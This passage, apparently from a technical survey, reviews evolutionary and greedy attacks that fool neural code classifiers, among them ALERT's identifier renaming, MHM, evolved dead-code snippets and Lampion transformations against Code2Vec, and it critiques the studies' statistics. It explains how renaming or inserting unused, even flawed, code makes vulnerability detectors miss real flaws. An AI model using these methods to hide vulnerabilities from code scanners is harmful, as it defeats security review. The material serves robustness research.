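One kind of run maximised the concept signal using a plain grammar, and the researchers assumed all the resulting programs were safe. The other minimised the signal using a grammar that forced a vulnerable construct into every program, and they assumed all of those programs were vulnerable. A classifier that relied on the concept should raise false alarms on the first set of programs and miss flaws in the second.

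The researchers ran 16 experiments, one for each combination of four concepts, two classifiers and two kinds of run. Each experiment had a population of 200 and lasted 12 generations, with an elite of four, a crossover probability of 0.9 and a mutation probability of 0.1. Each produced about 2,200 unique programs. The researchers split these into a higher-fitness half and a lower-fitness half, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, first for the stronger signal and then for the weaker one.

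| Classifier and assumed label | Cast | Brackets | Complexity | Array in, array out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-789, vulnerable | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CWE-789, safe | 100 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 50 / 70 |
| CWE-369, vulnerable | 20 / about 0 | 20 / about 0 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 10 |
| CWE-369, safe | 30 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 70 / 70 | 20 / 50 |

The allocation classifier recognised essentially all the programs with a forced flaw. It did worst on safe programs with a strong array-in, array-out signal, labelling half of them vulnerable. In one experiment with this classifier, the search for programs with a weak cast signal never reached a negative value of d, so even the "weak" half lay on the concept's side. The forced allocation code may itself have produced the signal.

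These results often contradict the sensitivity table. For the division-by-zero classifier, cyclomatic complexity had a sensitivity of 0.82, but a stronger complexity signal made no difference to its accuracy. The array-in, array-out concept had a sensitivity of only 0.15, yet a stronger signal raised the share of safe programs misclassified as vulnerable from 50 to 80 per cent, as large an increase as for casts (40 to 70 per cent). The allocation classifier had the maximum sensitivity to casts, but misclassified fewer safe programs as vulnerable when the cast signal was strong. This disagreement would be expected if the table measures how common a concept is.

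### Why the division-by-zero classifier did so badly

On these programs, the division-by-zero classifier did worse than chance. Averaged over the four concepts, it labelled about half of the supposedly safe programs vulnerable, but only about 18 per cent of the programs with a forced flaw. Ferretti and Saletta report that the classifiers were highly accurate on their training and test data, but do not explain the drop.

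The experiment's design partly explains this. The search pushed safe programs towards a strong signal and vulnerable ones towards a weak signal. For casts, brackets and arrays, this classifier was more likely to label a program vulnerable when the signal was stronger, so the search increased both false positives and false negatives.

The results for complexity need another explanation, because there the strength of the signal had no effect. The classifier labelled 30 per cent of the programs vulnerable whether or not the grammar had forced a flaw into them, which suggests that the forced lines had little influence on its output.

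One possible reason is the training data. Juliet supplies non-flawed code alongside its flawed functions, but the safe training examples left out everything from the CWE-369 category. The classifier could therefore have scored well without learning to distinguish an unsafe division from one protected by a check for zero. It could have relied on other features that the CWE-369 test programs share, and the evolved programs may lack those features. The allocation classifier had the same kind of training data and still recognised the forced flaws, perhaps because a huge allocation is easier to spot from the line itself. Whether a division fails depends on the divisor's value, which may come from elsewhere in the function.

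Another possibility is that the forced lines were often harmless. The evolved programs do not have to compile or run, and a division by zero does no damage in code that can never execute. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by inserting the same lines into ordinary Juliet functions, at places where they would run. If the classifier recognised the flaw there, the unfamiliar surrounding code would be the likely cause of the failures.

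Ferretti and Saletta see the results as evidence that large sets of adversarial examples exist. That conclusion depends on labels they assumed from the grammar and did not check for each program. They treat the plain grammar's output as safe because it is meaningless code, but meaningless code can still divide by zero if the grammar allows division, so some of the false alarms may have been correct.

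### Whether the classifier uses the concept

Even with reliable labels, a difference between the two halves of a population would not prove that the concept caused it. Fitness tends to improve over a run, so when the search maximises the signal, the strong half will contain more programs from late generations than the weak half. The halves may therefore also differ in length or in anything else that changed during the run. Programs from one run share ancestors, so 1,100 of them provide much less evidence than 1,100 independent programs would. Each experiment appears to be a single run, judging by its roughly 2,200 unique programs out of at most 2,400, so a difference between 90 and 80 per cent could come from one successful family of programs.

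It is also unclear what the signal measures. The separators were trained on Juliet functions, and those for casts misclassified 10 to 20 per cent of these functions. An evolutionary search favours any change that raises d, even one that adds no casts. Counting the casts in the evolved programs would show whether this happened, but the study uses only the separator to measure the presence of a concept. A more direct test would add a redundant cast, such as from integer to integer, to an existing program and check whether the model's output changes.

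*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) provides separate evidence that vulnerability detectors can ignore relevant information. It compared what the models rely on with the parts of the code that matter for a bug. The match with statements where a bug could occur was closer for better models but never strong, and the models did not follow the program paths that lead to the bug. Highlighting the relevant code in the input improved performance in 11 of 16 settings, by up to 9.57 points of F1, which combines missed flaws and false alarms.

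### Other uses of internal activity

Neuron coverage is an older way to steer a search from inside a network. It is modelled on code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code a set of tests executes. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) gives the classic definition, in which a neuron counts as activated if any of its outputs reaches a chosen threshold. *CoCoFuzzing* (2021) applied neuron coverage to neural models of code. It applies every available mutation to a seed program and keeps the mutant that activates the most neurons that the seed did not.

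This fitness needs neither labels nor human concepts, but it rewards all new activity equally, whether or not it affects the model's answer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites several studies that cast doubt on how well coverage guides test generation. The 2026 study describes coverage criteria as still largely unexplored for transformer language models.

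Recent work on concepts in code models has had aims other than finding test inputs. *ConceptCoder* (2026) trains vulnerability detectors to recognise, alongside their main task, seven concepts drawn from flaws such as memory leaks and buffer overflows. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, provides the concept labels. This training encourages a model to use the concepts, whereas Ferretti and Saletta looked for concepts in a model that had already been trained.

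*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) finds a direction for "code security" inside code-writing models and uses it to steer what they write. It derives the direction from pairs of vulnerable and corrected code, with the programming language, task and surrounding file kept the same within each pair. The direction stabilized with about 50 pairs, and the early and late layers contributed little to it. An evolutionary search could use such a direction as its fitness measure. Fitting a separator to such pairs would also address a weakness of the Juliet experiment, because a flawed function and its correction have far fewer irrelevant differences that the separator could pick up.

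## Renaming identifiers and inserting unused code in existing programs

Programs evolved from a grammar usually have no correct label. A search can avoid this problem by starting from a real, labelled function and making only edits that keep the label correct.

Renaming identifiers and inserting dead code are especially easy edits to control. Identifiers are the names a programmer gives to variables, functions and data structures, and dead code is code that never runs. Done correctly, neither edit can remove a flaw, so a vulnerable function stays vulnerable. The label of a safe function is slightly less certain after an edit. If the inserted code contains a buffer overflow that can never execute, the function is still safe to run, but a cautious reviewer might want the classifier to flag it anyway. An attack that makes the classifier miss a real vulnerability is therefore stronger evidence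 of a fault in the classifier than one that causes a false alarm.

### Choosing names that fit the code

ALERT, a tool by Yang and colleagues, renames local variables in C, Java and Python code. Its last step is a genetic algorithm, and much of its design limits which names the search may use, because a legal name can still look absurd. In a one-line C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, an earlier attack renamed the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT renamed it to `queue`. Both names changed the classifier's output, but only `queue` would probably go unnoticed by a developer reviewing the code.

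ALERT finds replacement names using the network that the classifier is based on, either CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT. This network was pre-trained to predict hidden tokens, so it can propose words that fit a given place in the code. At each occurrence of a variable, ALERT splits the name into tokens and uses the network to predict likely replacements for each token. It then combines the predictions into 60 candidate names.

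Some candidates fit the surrounding code but mean something quite different from the original name. ALERT therefore puts each candidate into the code, takes the vectors that the network computes for the candidate's tokens, and joins them into one long vector u. It does the same for the original name, which gives a vector v, and computes the cosine similarity

u · v / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For each occurrence of a variable, ALERT keeps the 30 most similar candidates. It then merges these lists and removes duplicates, keywords and invalid names. A variable that occurs in several places can end up with more than 30 substitutes.

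The attack still counts as black-box because it needs only the classifier's outputs and the public pre-trained network. But in the experiments, the attacker in effect knew which pre-trained network the classifier came from. An attacker who guessed the wrong network might get less effective names.

### Greedy replacement, then a genetic algorithm

ALERT begins with a greedy search, which changes one variable at a time and never goes back. To decide on the order, it replaces one occurrence of a name with a marker for an unknown token and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Let p(c) be that probability for the original code c, and p(c₋ᵢ) the probability with occurrence i hidden. The importance of a variable is the sum over all its occurrences:

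importance = Σᵢ [p(c) − p(c₋ᵢ)].

A variable that appears often can rank highly even if each occurrence matters little.

The greedy search takes the most important variable and tries each substitute throughout the function. If one changes the classifier's answer, the search stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that gives the correct label the lowest probability and moves on to the next variable. For five variables with 30 substitutes each, this takes at most 150 queries, plus one query per variable occurrence to measure importance.

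A greedy search, which renames one variable at a time and keeps the best name for each, can miss a solution. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a function as vulnerable with a probability of 0.90, and the function has two variables, a and b. Renaming a to x lowers the probability to 0.60, while renaming it to w lowers it only to 0.75, so the search keeps x. The best name for b is then z, which lowers the probability to 0.55, still above the 0.5 needed to change the label. Using w and z together would have lowered it to 0.45, but the search never tries this pair because it discarded w after testing it alone.

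When the greedy search fails, ALERT starts its genetic algorithm. Each individual's genotype pairs every original name with its current replacement, and each individual in the first population contains one of the replacements the greedy search chose. In the example, these individuals are (a: x, b: b) and (a: a, b: z). Fitness is the drop in the probability of the correct label, which is 0.30 for the first individual.

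Crossover can combine the two into (a: x, b: z), with a fitness of 0.35. If mutation then changes x to w, giving (a: w, b: z), the classifier's output changes. Mutation picks one pair at random and gives it a random substitute, so the probability of this change is 1/2 × 1/30, or 1 in 60. About 19 of the 64 children in each generation come from mutation, and the algorithm runs for at least ten generations, so it would probably find (a: w, b: z).

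The usefulness of the genetic algorithm depends on the number of variables. With one variable, the greedy search has already tried every possible version, so the genetic algorithm can add nothing. With two, there are 960 altered versions and the genetic algorithm may use 640 queries, so trying every version would not take many more. With five, there are 30⁵, or 24.3 million, ways to rename all the variables at once, and the genetic algorithm may use 1,600 queries, so a good search method could help considerably.

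### What the genetic algorithm adds

Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with an earlier renaming attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, introduced. MHM works on a single program instead of a population. At each step it picks a variable and a new name at random and measures how the probability of the correct label changes from p to p′. It then accepts the new name with probability

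min(1, (1 − p′) / (1 − p)).

A change from 0.90 to 0.82 gives a ratio of 1.8, so MHM always accepts it. The reverse change gives 0.56, so MHM accepts it a little over half the time. Accepting some setbacks lets MHM undo choices like x in the example. Because MHM uses the classifier's output to decide which changes to accept, it is a guided search, not a random baseline.

Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on two networks that classify programs by which of 104 programming problems they solve. One is an LSTM, which reads the tokens in sequence, and the other, ASTNN, works on the program's syntax tree. Neither is a transformer. MHM fooled the LSTM on 71.3 per cent of 1,000 correctly classified programs and ASTNN on 92.1 per cent.

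They also tried a genetic algorithm designed for English text, which replaces words with similar words. It fooled the LSTM in 92.5 per cent of cases, but only 11.1 per cent of the resulting programs were valid, so its real success rate was 10.3 per cent. This result shows how important it is to use a genotype that can represent only valid programs. It is not evidence against evolutionary search, because the two methods were allowed to make different edits.

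For their own comparison, Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same substitute names as ALERT. They used three tasks: detecting vulnerable C functions, deciding whether two Java methods do the same thing (clone detection), and identifying which of 70 programmers wrote a Python file. They also reported the greedy search alone. These are the success rates in per cent, with the genetic algorithm's contribution in percentage points:

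| Model and task | MHM | Greedy search alone | Full ALERT | Added by the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 35.66 | 49.42 | 53.62 | 4.20 |
| CodeBERT, clones | 20.05 | 23.20 | 27.79 | 4.59 |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 19.27 | 30.28 | 35.78 | 5.50 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 55.17 | 71.98 | 76.95 | 4.97 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 3.42 | 6.75 | 7.96 | 1.21 |
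| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 32.11 | 46.79 | 61.47 | 14.68 |

The greedy search alone beat MHM in all six cases and accounts for most of ALERT's success. The genetic algorithm found 6 to 24 per cent of the adversarial examples. Its largest gain, 14.68 points, comes from a very small sample. All the authorship rates correspond to whole numbers out of 109 files, so this gain is 16 files, and the 5.50 points for CodeBERT are six files.

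Adding the genetic algorithm produced these gains but nearly tripled the number of queries. The greedy search alone used 82.57 per cent fewer queries than MHM, and full ALERT used 49.62 per cent fewer, which is about 17 and 50 queries for every 100 by MHM. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the extra examples a random search would have found by trying the same number of combinations.

The rates also depend heavily on the classifier. The two vulnerability detectors were right on only about 64 per cent of their test functions, against about 97 per cent for the clone detectors. A detector with such low accuracy probably gives many of its correct answers with a probability not far above 0.5, so a small change in that probability is enough to reverse them. In *HogVul*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran ALERT against newly trained detectors on functions from the same two C projects.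 It succeeded in 79.02 per cent of cases on GraphCodeBERT, close to the original figure, but in 78.35 per cent on CodeBERT, about 25 points more than in the original experiment. A success rate therefore applies to one fine-tuned classifier in one set-up, and can be quite different for another classifier with the same architecture.

### Natural names and fine-tuning

To find out whether the new names looked natural, Yang and colleagues asked four people with at least four years of programming experience to compare 100 C functions with altered versions, shown side by side. The participants didn't know which method had produced each version. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. ALERT's names scored 3.95 on average. The original MHM's names scored much lower, although the paper gives their average as 2.18 in its introduction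 and 1.86 in its results section.

When MHM used ALERT's substitutes, its ratings were only slightly below ALERT's, so the improvement comes almost entirely from the list of permitted names rather than from the search. Yang and colleagues also chose short functions, of at most 200 tokens, from those that all three methods had successfully attacked. Functions that are harder to attack may need more renaming, which could make them look less natural.

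Yang and colleagues then used ALERT to improve the classifiers. They ran it on the training functions and added one altered version of each to the training data. If ALERT had failed on a function, they used the version that came closest to causing a misclassification. After further fine-tuning, CodeBERT correctly classified 87.59 per cent of the adversarial examples that ALERT had found in the test data, and GraphCodeBERT 92.32 per cent. The original classifiers scored zero on these examples, since each was a case they got wrong.

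The old adversarial examples mostly stopped working against the new classifiers, but Yang and colleagues did not run the search again, so ALERT might still find new ones that work. They also do not report whether accuracy on ordinary functions changed.

Zhang and colleagues did repeat their attack after retraining, and the improvement was much smaller. They added 2,000 adversarial examples to the training data, trained new networks from scratch, and let MHM search for new names. Its success rate fell from 71.3 to 46.4 per cent on the LSTM and from 92.1 to 54.7 per cent on ASTNN. Accuracy on ordinary programs rose by 1.1 points for the LSTM and barely changed for ASTNN.

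### Evolving code that never runs

A search can also evolve an addition to a function instead of changing its names, leaving the original text as it is. In *Deceiving neural source code classifiers*, Ferretti and Saletta (2021) did this with grammatical evolution. They tested a network they had trained to detect buffer overflows in C functions. The network was convolutional, not a transformer, and applied small filters to short runs of neighbouring tokens.

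In Saletta's thesis, the genotype decodes through a simplified C grammar into a snippet that can declare variables, use pointers and arrays, and call a few standard functions. The search inserts the snippet just before the closing bracket of a labelled function, after any `return` statement. The fitness is the network's output for the whole altered function, which the search minimises for a vulnerable function and maximises for a safe one. Each run lasted 33 generations and took less than a minute. Saletta reports that every run changed the network's classification, but does not say how many functions the experiment covered.

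The researchers then tested whether the snippets worked in other functions. Into each function in the test set, they inserted a random snippet evolved to produce the wrong answer. They used both snippets evolved inside another function and snippets evolved as standalone functions.

| Test set | Vulnerable functions missed | Safe functions flagged | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
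| Unchanged | 24% | 5% | 0.42 |
| With snippets evolved alone | 49% | 32% | 0.06 |
| With snippets evolved inside another function | 70% | 83% | 0.02 |

The last column measures how well the network ranks vulnerable functions above safe ones, with 1 being a perfect score. A random ranking would score about the same as the proportion of functions that are vulnerable, which is roughly 4 per cent based on the other published figures. With the inserted snippets, the network's ranking was at best slightly better than chance.

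An attacker could therefore evolve a snippet once, using their own function, and paste it into other code without querying the classifier again. The result also suggests that the snippets exploited a general weakness of the network rather than a peculiarity of the function in which they evolved. But the thesis gives no results for random snippets from the same grammar, which might also have confused the network.

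The insertion method can also break the guarantee. Many C functions return no value and run until the closing bracket, so a snippet inserted just before that bracket would run and could change what the function does. Saletta does not mention excluding such functions. A snippet could also declare a variable that the function has already declared, which would stop the program from compiling.

### An evolution strategy for names and unused code

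*Evolutionary Approaches for Adversarial Attacks on Neural Source Code Classifiers* (Mercuri, Saletta and Ferretti, 2023) inserts code in blocks whose condition is always false, such as `while (1==2)`, so the inserted code never runs. It also tests renaming, in separate experiments. The target network was trained to detect a broader class of memory-buffer errors, but it was again convolutional, so the results are not direct evidence about transformer models of code.

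The search started from 1,133 C functions, all labelled vulnerable, and aimed to bring the network's output below 0.5, the threshold for classifying a function as safe. It used a stricter target of 0.1 to get well clear of that threshold.

The genotype for renaming lists the function's name followed by its other identifiers. Mutation goes through the identifiers and, with a fixed probability, replaces each one throughout the function with a random word that the function does not already use. The words come either from a list of about 450,000 English words or from a list of about 30, most of them related to security, such as `buffer_overflow` and `out_of_bounds`. For unused code, the genotype ends with an extra entry for each inserted block. Mutation can add a random block from a prepared library but never removes one. There are two libraries, one of harmless instructions and one of code that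 would introduce a flaw if it ran.

The search is a (µ, λ) evolution strategy, in which the mutated copies replace their parents. Even the best individual does not survive into the next generation, but the algorithm keeps a separate record of the best one so far. Mercuri and colleagues do not give their values for µ and λ, so readers cannot work out how many queries each attack needed.

They tried four mutation probabilities and ran each experiment three times. For the lowest and highest probabilities, the table gives the success rate in the worst run and the approximate number of generations until the output reached 0.1.

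| Edit | Success at 0.01 | Success at 0.25 | Generations at 0.01 | Generations at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, English words | 96.1% | 100% | 100 | 9 |
| Renaming, short list | 100% | 99.9% | 11 | 2 |
| Harmless unused code | 90% | 99.5% | 65 | 13 |
| Flawed unused code | 90% | 99.6% | 75 | 13 |

Adding flawed code made functions look safer to the network, and it worked as well as adding harmless code. This is odd because the network was supposed to detect memory errors. The renaming results are odd in a similar way. The names `out_of_bounds` and `out_of_bounds_write` were consistently among the most frequent in successful attacks with the short list, although one might expect such words to make a function look more dangerous. Mercuri and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned a bias from how these words occur in its training data.

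The network's vocabulary is another possible explanation. In the 2021 experiment, the tokenizer ignored all but the 10,000 most frequent words in the training data. If the 2023 network had a similar tokenizer, it would have ignored most of the 450,000 English words, and renaming a variable would often have had the same effect as deleting its name. Many words would then have been interchangeable, which is consistent with the most frequent English words varying widely between runs. But it doesn't explain why the same few words were repeatedly the most frequent in the short list. Replacing every name with a meaningless string outside the vocabulary would show how much of the effect came from losing the old names.

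Mercuri and colleagues describe the edit as renaming variables, but their description of the genotype also includes the names of functions and structures. They do not say whether the search left alone the names of functions defined elsewhere, such as the standard C function `strcpy`. Renaming those functions would break the program. It would also hide legitimate evidence of a vulnerability, since careless use of `strcpy` is a well-known cause of buffer overflows.

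### Transformers, starting labels and chance

Other work has found that unused code can fool transformers as well. Yang, He and colleagues tested DIP, an attack that inserts unused code without an evolutionary search, again on C functions from the projects in the ALERT study. It succeeded against 59.75 per cent of functions on CodeBERT and 49.45 per cent on GraphCodeBERT. These rates are far below 90 per cent, but the attacks, data and networks all differ from those of Mercuri and colleagues, so the gap can't be attributed to the architecture alone. The position of the inserted code may also matter, because a transformer like CodeBERT takes at most 512 tokens as input, and a block added at the end of a function already longer than that would be cut off.

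Unused code is also easier to defend against than renaming. A block that starts with `while (1==2)` looks suspicious to a human reviewer, and a program can remove the most obvious cases before the classifier runs.

The 2023 success rates may also include functions that the network misclassified before any attack. Mercuri and colleagues describe their aim as changing the network's answer from vulnerable to safe, but they never state that it initially classified all 1,133 functions as vulnerable. The similar network in Saletta's thesis missed 24 per cent of vulnerable functions before any change. At that rate, about 272 of the 1,133 functions would have counted as successes without an attack. Excluding them would lower the 90 per cent rates to about 87 per cent and the 96.1 per cent rate to about 95 per cent.

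It is much less certain that evolution was necessary. With the short list of names and a mutation probability of 0.25, the search reached its target in about two generations. Selection had little time to act, so most of the progress must have come from random renaming. The slower runs are not good evidence of a harder search, because in a function with ten identifiers, a mutation probability of 0.01 leaves about 90 per cent of the copies identical to their parents, and many generations pass with little change.

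The experiments with unused code took about 13 generations even at the highest mutation probability, so selection had more chances to favour effective blocks. But the functions also grew over those generations, and adding the same number of blocks at random might have lowered the output just as much. Mercuri and colleagues argue that evolutionary pressure explores the network's behaviour more efficiently than random sampling, but they report no random baseline for either kind of edit.

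## Evolving sequences of code changes, and the comparison with random testing

Renaming and adding unused code are only two of the edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Applis and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve sequences of edits, chosen from several kinds. They also ran random testing for comparison, which the studies of evolved functions, new names and unused code did not do.

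### A list of changes as the genotype

The edits come from Lampion, an open-source tool for testing code models that Applis, Panichella and van Deursen presented in 2021. Lampion works on a program's syntax tree, in which each node stands for one element of the program, such as a statement, an expression or a name. The search could use seven of Lampion's changes to Java code:

- wrap an expression in `if (true)`
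- put an expression in the `else` branch of an `if (false)`
- add an unused variable
- rename a variable
- rename a parameter
- wrap an expression in an identity lambda, a small function that returns its input unchanged
- add a neutral element, such as `+ 0` after a number

Take a method that adds 1 to its argument:

```java
int next(int n) {
    int step = 1;
    return n + step;
}
```

Renaming the variable, adding a neutral element and wrapping the body in `if (true)` turns it into this:

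```java
int next(int n) {
    if (true) {
        int raging_racoon = 1 + 0;
        return n + raging_racoon;
    } else {
        return 0;      // never runs
    }
}
```

Lampion adds the `else` branch because a method that returns a value would not compile without it (Applis, 2024, *Tool-Driven Quality Assurance for Functional Programming and Machine Learning*).

The genotype is a list of pairs, each consisting of a node in the syntax tree and the change to make there. Every individual starts as the original program with one random change at one random node, and its list can grow to 20 changes.

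Crossover lines up two parents' lists and decides at random, position by position, whether to swap the entries. Suppose one parent is (node 3, `if (true)`), (node 7, rename) and the other is (node 5, unused variable), (node 2, neutral element), (node 9, lambda). If the algorithm swaps only the first position, one child is (node 5, unused variable), (node 7, rename), and the other is (node 3, `if (true)`), (node 2, neutral element), (node 9, lambda). The lambda entry stays in place because the shorter parent has no third entry to swap with it.

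Mutation alters about half of the children. One time in five it deletes a random change, which helps to clear out changes that have no effect. Otherwise it adds changes in steps, the first with probability σ, the next with probability σ², then σ³, until a step fails. Applis and colleagues set σ to 2/3 and state that this adds three changes on average. But the second step happens only if the first succeeded, and the third only if both did, so the expected number is

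σ + σ³ + σ⁶ + σ¹⁰ + … ≈ 1.07.

If σⁿ were instead the overall probability of an nth addition, the average would be 2. It would be 3 only if the first addition always happened and each later one followed with probability 2/3. Either the lists grew more slowly than Applis and colleagues intended, or their program differed from their description.

### The model and the score

The tested model was Code2Vec, a neural network from 2019 that is not a transformer. It predicts a method's name from its body. It samples paths between leaves of the body's syntax tree, 200 by default, and converts each path into a vector. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors and compares the result with the vectors of names in its vocabulary. Wrapping code in a pointless `if` alters the network's input considerably because the new nodes lengthen existing paths and create others.

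Two scores measure the quality of the suggested names. F1 compares the words in the suggested name with those in the real one. If the real name is `CountLines` and the model suggests `Count`, all the suggested words are right, so precision is 1, but the suggestion contains only half of the real words, so recall is 0.5. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 0.67 here. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) uses the model's ranked list of suggestions. A correct name in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2 and in third place 1/3, and MRR is the average over all methods.

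The formal task is to find a damaging variant of one program, but this experiment measured fitness over a whole sample of programs. Applis and colleagues write that they apply a change to every program in the sample. This is hard to reconcile with a genotype that names specific nodes, since node 7 of one program has no counterpart in another. The study grew out of a master's thesis, *Guided Metamorphic Transformations for Testing the Robustness of Trained Code2Vec Models* (Marang, 2022), which describes a simpler scheme. Its genotype is a plain list of changes, and the tool makes each change at a random place in every class. The later experiment may have worked the same way. If so, the search evolves a list of changes that makes the model worse on average, rather than an adversarial example of any particular method.

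### Ten points against three

Applis and colleagues used a population of only 10, because scoring ten individuals took 2 to 10 minutes. They selected individuals in tournaments of four. They ran each search ten times, for up to 360 minutes each. The genetic algorithm also stopped when its best score had not improved for eight generations, and most experiments ended after about four hours.

These are the scores when the goal was to lower F1:

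| Generation | F1, random | F1, genetic | MRR, random | MRR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Genetic search lowered F1 by ten points, a fifth of its original value, and random search lowered it by three.

The random F1 scores rise from 0.50 to 0.51 at the start, which could not happen if the column showed the lowest F1 found so far. It must show something else, perhaps an average or the best of each generation's new candidates. The genetic algorithm keeps its best results, because parents compete with their offspring for places in the next generation. This difference alone could produce a gap between the two methods. Suppose that random lists of changes give F1 scores with an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of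 0.02. The best of 150 such lists, the number the genetic algorithm scores in 15 generations, would be about 0.43 even with an unguided search.

In Marang's experiments, as in the later study, genetic search reduced the model's performance more than random changes did. On 30 files containing 267 methods, F1 fell from 0.598 to 0.506 with genetic search and to 0.572 with random changes. Random changes therefore had a little over a quarter of the effect of genetic search, compared with three tenths in the later study. To check whether genetic search did better only because it made more changes, Marang compared it with 5, 10 and 20 random changes, and also compared the best results of both searches for each number of changes. Genetic search did better in both comparisons. This is better evidence that selection helped, provided that both searches scored about the same number of candidates. Marang's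 work does not independently confirm the later study, because he worked with the same colleagues, model and tool.

The two studies differ on which changes do the most damage. Applis and colleagues found `if (true)` and the identity lambda most often in the successful lists, and variable renaming least often. They attribute this to the number of nodes each change adds to the syntax tree: six for the `if`, five for the lambda and none for renaming. In Marang's experiments, `if (false)` was among the most common changes and `if (true)` was rare, though the two alter the tree in similar ways. With ten runs per experiment, a change may become common because it happened to be in an early individual that did well.

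### Numbers that do not fit together

Applis and colleagues report 14,000 runs (350 programs, two algorithms, two scores and ten repetitions) and a total computing time of about 400 hours. At four hours each, the runs would take 56,000 hours. A total of 400 hours would leave less than two minutes per run, which is not enough to score a single population.

A count of 80 runs would fit much better. Two algorithms, two scores and two directions (up and down) make eight experiments, each run ten times. If the 40 genetic runs took four hours each and the 40 random runs used their full six, the total is exactly 400 hours. This reading is also consistent with computing fitness over the whole sample, since there would be no separate search for each program.

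The sample size is also unclear. Applis and colleagues describe the sample as 350 files in one place and 350 methods in another, and later refer to a dataset of 680 methods. If 350 files contained 680 methods, there would be about two methods per file, whereas Marang's files from the same collection had about nine.

They also describe random search as about half as good as genetic search, but its three points of F1 are less than a third of genetic search's ten. According to the text, random search needed three generations for each point of F1 and genetic search needed two, but the table implies nearly five for random search and about one and a half for genetic search. Applis reprinted the study in his doctoral thesis without resolving any of these discrepancies.

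These caveats make the size of genetic search's advantage uncertain and leave unclear how many independent runs support it. They don't reverse the main result, because genetic search is ahead in every row of the table after the first.

### The searches that failed

Applis and colleagues also tried to lower MRR, to raise it, and to raise F1. None of these searches did better than random changes.

The failure to raise MRR is puzzling because the search for a lower F1 raised MRR from 0.56 to 0.68 as a side effect. The damaging lists of changes therefore also had high MRR scores, and a search rewarded for high MRR should have found them. Applis and colleagues suggest that the search failed because Code2Vec was trained for F1, not MRR. But fitness depends only on the model's answers, so the score used in training makes no difference to selection. Marang's experiments also count against this explanation,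 because his genetic algorithm lowered the same model's MRR from 0.531 to 0.445, while random changes lowered it to 0.472.

A mistake in the search program is more likely, and Applis and colleagues suspect the genetic search. The failed searches used all seven changes about equally often, as random search did, which would be expected if selection received no usable score. In describing the experiments, Applis and colleagues also treat a lower MRR as an improvement, although a higher MRR is better. A reversed sign in the program might explain why MRR appears to rise as F1 falls. They attribute the rise instead to shorter suggestions, which lose partial credit in F1 but are closer to the typical length of the real names. Publishing the ranked suggestions for a few methods would help to decide between these explanations.

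The search failed to raise F1 for a simpler reason. Each list of changes applied to the whole sample, so a change that helped with some methods hurt others. Applis and colleagues considered evolving separate changes for each file but advise against it. With 680 methods, even raising one method's score from 0 to 1 would raise the average by only about 0.15 percentage points, and they estimate that a visible improvement would take hundreds of generations. This objection applies only if the fitness is still the average over the sample. ALERT, the renaming attack, avoids the problem by running a separate search for each function and scoring each one separately.

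Applis and colleagues also wanted lists that did a lot of damage with few changes, because a method with one odd line looks more natural than one with ten. They combined the two goals in a weighted sum, but the search stalled because the damage was nearly proportional to the number of changes. Suppose that every change lowers F1 by 0.01 and that the combined fitness subtracts a penalty of 0.01 per change. A list of three changes then scores 0.03 − 0.03 and a list of ten scores 0.10 − 0.10. Every list has a fitness of zero, so selection cannot favor any of them. Pareto methods keep the goals separate and do not need such a sum.

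### What a fair comparison requires

Both searches need the same budget, permitted changes, starting programs and maximum number of changes, and both should report the best result they have found so far. The random search in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025), for example, kept its best candidate and ran on the same language models, inputs and settings as the four genetic algorithms, although the inputs were ordinary text instead of code.

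Applis and colleagues limited the search by time because scoring took minutes and the genetic operations took less than ten seconds. Time is a reasonable measure of computing effort on one's own computer, but unlike the number of queries, it depends on the machine and on what else is running. In their experiment, scoring one individual took one query per method in the sample, so 15 generations of ten individuals would need 102,000 queries with 680 methods.

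Tuning also uses queries. Marang chose his rates for crossover, mutation and growth by trying all 27 combinations of three values for each. Random search has fewer parameters to tune. If a tester tunes the genetic algorithm on the same programs used for the comparison, its advantage over random search may partly reflect the extra attempts.

Since both searches rely on chance, one run of each proves little. Suppose that three runs of a genetic algorithm lower a score by 8, 9 and 10 points, and three random runs lower it by 3, 4 and 9. The Vargha-Delaney effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen genetic run beats a randomly chosen random run, with a tie counting as half a win:

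Â₁₂ = (wins + ties / 2) / number of pairs.

The run with 8 points beats two of the random runs, the run with 9 beats two and ties with one, and the run with 10 beats all three. Counting the tie as half a win, that makes 7.5 wins in nine pairs, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither search tends to do better.

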